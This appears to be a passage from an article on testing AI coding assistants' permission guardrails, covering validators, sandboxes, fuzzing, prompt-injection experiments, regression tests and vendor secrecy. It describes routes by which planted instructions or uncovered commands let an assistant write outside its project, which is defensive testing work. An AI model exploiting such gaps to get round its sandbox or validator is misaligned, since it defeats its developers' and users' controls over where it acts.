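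A controlled experiment measures how often the model successfully writes outside the project, either during ordinary tasks or when misled by planted instructions. It may never trigger the second fault, because a model seldom has a reason to use `--log`. A sandbox test runs a fixed program on every supported system and reveals where the sandbox is missing. Where the sandbox works, the test also shows that `show --log` can't write outside the project. The path fault may remain even there, because some sandboxes cover shell commands but not the harness's own file-editing tool. A code reviewer could find all three faults, but only by reading the start-up code as well as the validator.

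The costs in the table are rough estimates for a small team.

| Method | Would reveal | Would miss | Cost | Repeatable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The rule as the model describes it | All three faults | Minutes | Partly, since answers vary between sessions |
| Manual testing | The path fault, and `--log` if the tester reads the manual | Combinations that the tester doesn't think of | Hours or days of skilled work | Each recorded test is, but another tester would choose different ones |
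| Fuzzing the validator | The path fault, and `--log` if the fuzzer has the options | The missing sandbox, and effects that the oracle doesn't record | Days to build, then very little per test | Yes, with saved inputs and the same version |
| Controlled experiment | How often the whole assistant writes outside the project | Rare failures, and attacks unlike the test scenarios | Hundreds of model runs | Only as a rate, and only while the model stays the same |
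| Sandbox test | The missing sandbox, and whether the sandbox stops `show --log` | Faults in tools that the sandbox doesn't cover | A day or two to prepare the machines, then seconds per run | Yes, with the same machine image |
| Code review | All three faults, if the reviewer recognises them | How the model behaves | Hours per file, plus access to the code | Partly, since reviewers notice different things |

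### What an hour of testing finds

Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, measured the effort that four testing methods take on conventional software. They tested OpenMRS, an open-source medical-records system with nearly four million lines of code. The methods were scripted manual testing, in which the tester writes the test cases in advance; exploratory testing, in which the tester invents them along the way; dynamic tools, which automatically attack the running program; and static tools, which scan its source code for suspicious patterns.

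| Method | Flaws found | Flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 2.22 |
| Static tools | 823 | 1.17 |
| Scripted manual testing | 37 | 0.69 |
| Dynamic tools | 23 | 0.55 |

The hourly rates are a fairer comparison than the totals, which reflect different amounts of work. The rates come from teams of graduate students. Exploratory testing was the fastest method and found more severe flaws than the static tools did. Each method found flaws that the other three missed. One of the dynamic tools raised 2,862 alerts that the researchers had to sort by hand, and about 91% of them were false.

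This ranking may not hold for a coding assistant. A fuzzer that compares files before and after each command should raise far fewer false alarms than that tool did. But the study is good evidence for combining methods, and skilled testers still need automated tools. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of static analysers, notes that penetration testing is costly, depends heavily on the tester's expertise, and can overlook simple flaws that tools find systematically.

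### Reviewing permission code

Static tools like those that found 823 flaws in OpenMRS may be of little use on permission code. In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Kwon (2026) examined five files of 100 to 219 lines from the permission and governance modules of open-source agents. Four were program code and one was written instructions for an agent. Semgrep, a widely used static tool, found nothing in the four code files. Such tools look for known patterns, but a permission fault can be well-formed code with the wrong meaning. For example, the code in one file records a single-session approval under the label for permanent approval.

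Kwon then tested whether a language model could do better. A quality-assurance engineer, who was not an expert programmer, first read the files and listed eight defects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the same files in two ways. The structured review followed a written protocol that covered design, security, interfaces and maintainability, with a second pass to challenge the findings. The unstructured review used only a general request to find all design and security defects. The table shows how many of the engineer's defects each review found.

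| | Structured, full matches | Structured, full or partial | Unstructured, full matches | Unstructured, full or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run, one pass | 2 of 8 (25%) | 5 of 8 (62%) | 0 of 8 (0%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Retest, three passes | 6 of 24 (25%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |

In the first run, both reviews took place in the same session, and the grader knew which was which. For the retest, Kwon used separate sessions and a grader who didn't know which method had been used, and the structured review's lead in full matches shrank to one in 24.

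Overall recall is low partly because three of the eight defects were truncated or badly formatted text in the instruction file, which neither kind of review ever found. Without those three, the retest figures for full matches rise to 6 of 15 (40%) and 5 of 15 (33%), but most of the defects still lack a full match. One non-expert compiled the list of defects, so it may also omit serious flaws that nobody noticed.

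The reviews also raised false alarms. Kwon pooled the findings from the first run and had models from three companies grade them with their origins hidden. Each grader judged between 10% and 20% of the findings factually wrong. None of the seven findings that had the highest severity grade kept it. One of them reported a parsing failure that left a list of read-only tools empty, which was safe because an empty list approves nothing automatically.

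A larger test with 184 runs compared two sizes of Claude model on 13 files with 16 known defects and seven repaired files as controls. Kwon fixed the design and criteria in advance. Counting partial matches, the structured protocol scored 7.3 percentage points lower than a one-sentence request (95% interval 1.0 to 14.6). Counting only full matches, the larger model scored 16.7 points higher than the smaller one (7.3 to 26.0). Kwon developed the structured protocol, so a published result against it is fairly credible, though the test covered only one family of models.

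For a developer, the practical lesson is to use a strong model with a short request, run it several times, and confirm each finding with a test. A review that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is sound.

### From a policy to a release

The work starts with a policy written in terms of effects. For the invented rule, it could read: "No program that the assistant starts, directly or indirectly, may create, change, rename or delete a file outside the project folder." This wording covers `show --log` without naming it. The policy also needs exceptions for temporary files and for the folders where package managers store downloads, because otherwise an ordinary test run violates it and developers learn to ignore the alarms. A second sentence should cover settings files inside the project that can make an editor start a program outside the sandbox.

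Next, the developer collects the rules from the documentation, the settings and the assistant's self-report in one list. The developer then writes a test wherever two sources conflict.

Developers test the validator before the whole assistant because validator tests are fast and give the same result each time. Review works best before fuzzing, since the reviewer can note which programs, options and kinds of path the fuzzer should try. If developers skip testing the validator on its own, they will keep using expensive model runs to find faults that a simple script could have found.

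The developer then tests the whole assistant with ordinary tasks, unsafe requests and prompt injections, and records its replies, its tool calls, the effects on the machine and whether it completed the task. Before these runs, the developer has to confirm that the outer boundary around the test machine works. The developer can fully test the product's own sandbox afterwards by running a fixed program on each supported operating system, and again after a restart.

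Every repaired flaw becomes a regression test, which the developer reruns for each new version to make sure the flaw hasn't returned. The following simplified test covers the neighbouring folder. It runs on a disposable machine with the sandbox off, so that only the path check can stop the write:

```python
def test_neighbouring_folder():
    target = NEIGHBOUR / "marker.txt"
    attempt_write(target, path_check=False)
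    assert target.exists()       # the test can detect a forbidden write
    target.unlink()              # delete the marker again
    attempt_write(target, path_check=True)
    assert not target.exists()   # the path check stops the write
```

Without the first half, the test would also pass if `attempt_write` were broken and never wrote anything. The developer should add tests for variants of each flaw, such as links and paths with dots, because a repair that blocks only the reported example may still allow similar ones. The developer should also rerun the tests when the model changes, even if the harness stays the same.

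A reproducible write outside the project in any configuration the vendor supports should stop a release, even if only one test in 10,000 triggered it. If the validator allowed the write but the sandbox stopped it, the release should still wait unless the sandbox is always on and covers every route to the same effect. A failed regression test should also stop the release. So should a test whose first half fails, because the developer then has no result.

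Failures that depend on a model need a different rule, because no number of runs can show that their rate is zero. The developer can replay the recorded tool call without the model that proposed it. If the forbidden write goes through every time, the fault is in ordinary code and the release should stop. If a reviewing model approves it only sometimes, the developer has to compare the failure rate with a limit set before the test. A wrong self-report alone needn't delay a release, although the developer should find out where the model got its answer.

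### Having a control and testing it

Many projects have guardrails but few tests of how well those guardrails withstand attacks. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub in May 2026. The sample includes Codex and Gemini CLI. Thirty of the projects are coding assistants, 42 automate software engineering, and the rest include browser agents and personal assistants.

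Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests. They recorded where the agent could act, which controls limited it, which tests existed, and which chains of events could lead to a sensitive action. They had to support every label with something visible in the project's files. Automated searches and a language model helped find candidates, which people then checked.

| Visible in the project's files | Projects | Share |
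|---|---|---|
| Approval or authorisation controls | 143 of 156 that can act over a network | 91.7% |
| Sandboxing or isolation | 107 of 153 that can access files | 69.9% |
| Conventional software tests | 137 of 157 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 of 157 | 60.5% |
| Prompt-injection or similar adversarial tests | 8 of 157 | 5.1% |

The first row includes projects with approval prompts and projects that require a credential before another program can use the agent's interface. The fourth row includes any project with at least one security test, even if most of its controls have none. Dai and colleagues caution that their labels record whether a control or test exists, not whether it works. They also did not measure how often reviewers agreed, so small differences between the shares mean little. But the gap between the first and last rows is far too large for labelling errors to explain.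 Closed-source products may differ, and a vendor may keep its adversarial tests private.

Dai and colleagues recommend that each powerful action have a test that fails when someone removes the required control. The regression test above meets this standard because deleting the path check would make its last line fail.

Mutation testing applies the same idea automatically. A tool makes small faulty changes to a program, one at a time, and checks whether any existing test fails. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) used it on ten open-source agents, including the coding assistants Aider, Roo Code and Kimi Code. They focused on the parts of the harness that depend on the model's output, such as the code that turns a tool call into an action. On average, the projects' tests ran 44% of the lines in these parts and detected 33.6% of the inserted faults. Detection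 ranged from 3.6% for RD-Agent, a research agent, to 70.9% for Kimi Code.

Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 decision points in this code. The tests exercised every outcome at only a quarter of them and didn't reach half of them at all. Coverage was highest for decisions that enforce a policy, with every outcome tested for 15 of 30. The researchers suggest that these are easy to test because a stand-in that returns "allow" or "deny" can replace the policy. Such a test shows that the harness follows the decision, but it doesn't check whether the real policy decides correctly.

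A good mutation score doesn't prove that a guardrail is sound. Roo Code had the second-highest score of the ten agents, 60.9%, yet its validator allowed 74.5% of the misuse commands that Li had taken from program manuals. The two studies may have used different versions, but both results could hold for the same version, because mutation testing changes rules that are in the code and can't reveal a rule that the developer never wrote.

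### Should vendors publish the rules?

Publishing a guardrail's rules helps both testers and attackers, as the leak of Claude Code's source did. Saltzer and Schroeder made the classic argument for openness in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). In a passage Shostack quotes in *Friday Star Wars*, they say protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to keep secret, rather than on attackers' ignorance of the design. Many reviewers can then examine the design without weakening it, and sceptical users can judge it for themselves. They add that keeping a widely distributed system secret is unrealistic. Shostack notes that many people dispute the principle.

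The point about wide distribution applies to coding assistants because the harness runs on every user's machine. Beber could read Claude Code's validator well before the leak. A guardrail that works only while its rules are hidden will therefore eventually fail. Claude Code's limit on how many parts of a command the validator would analyse depended on secrecy in this way.

The same dispute extends to system prompts. In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It warns that attackers can work out many guardrails just by using a product. Yet it also lists the exposure of internal rules as a risk, giving the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt reveals a daily transaction limit of $5,000. Knowing the limit helps an attacker only if the bank relies on the chatbot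 to enforce it, rather than on a payment system that rejects larger transfers.

OWASP's 2026 list replaces this entry with a broader category, "hidden context exposure", according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The security company SecureFlag explains that the new category also covers tool descriptions and other text the application adds to the model's context, and advises developers to assume that attackers can discover all of it.

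Vendors have a better case for secrecy about how they detect attacks. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, writes that attackers increasingly map a system's guardrails before they attack, so detecting this probing early is critical. Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI systems, published the article on its website, but the argument is sound for defences on a vendor's servers, where the vendor has a chance to notice every attempt, unlike with a local validator. If a vendor suspends any account with 20 blocked commands in an hour, an attacker who knows the number can stop at 19. The vendor can't fix this, because any published threshold has a safe number just below it.

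Vendors also have good reason to withhold the inputs that trigger a flaw until users have a fix. A commentary from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, argues that secrecy works in many cases, though vendors should not depend on it as their primary protection. It adds that people who publish flaws and attack methods to force repairs often harm the public. Neither reason justifies hiding the policy itself, because users need to know where an assistant may write before they can decide which files to keep out of its reach.
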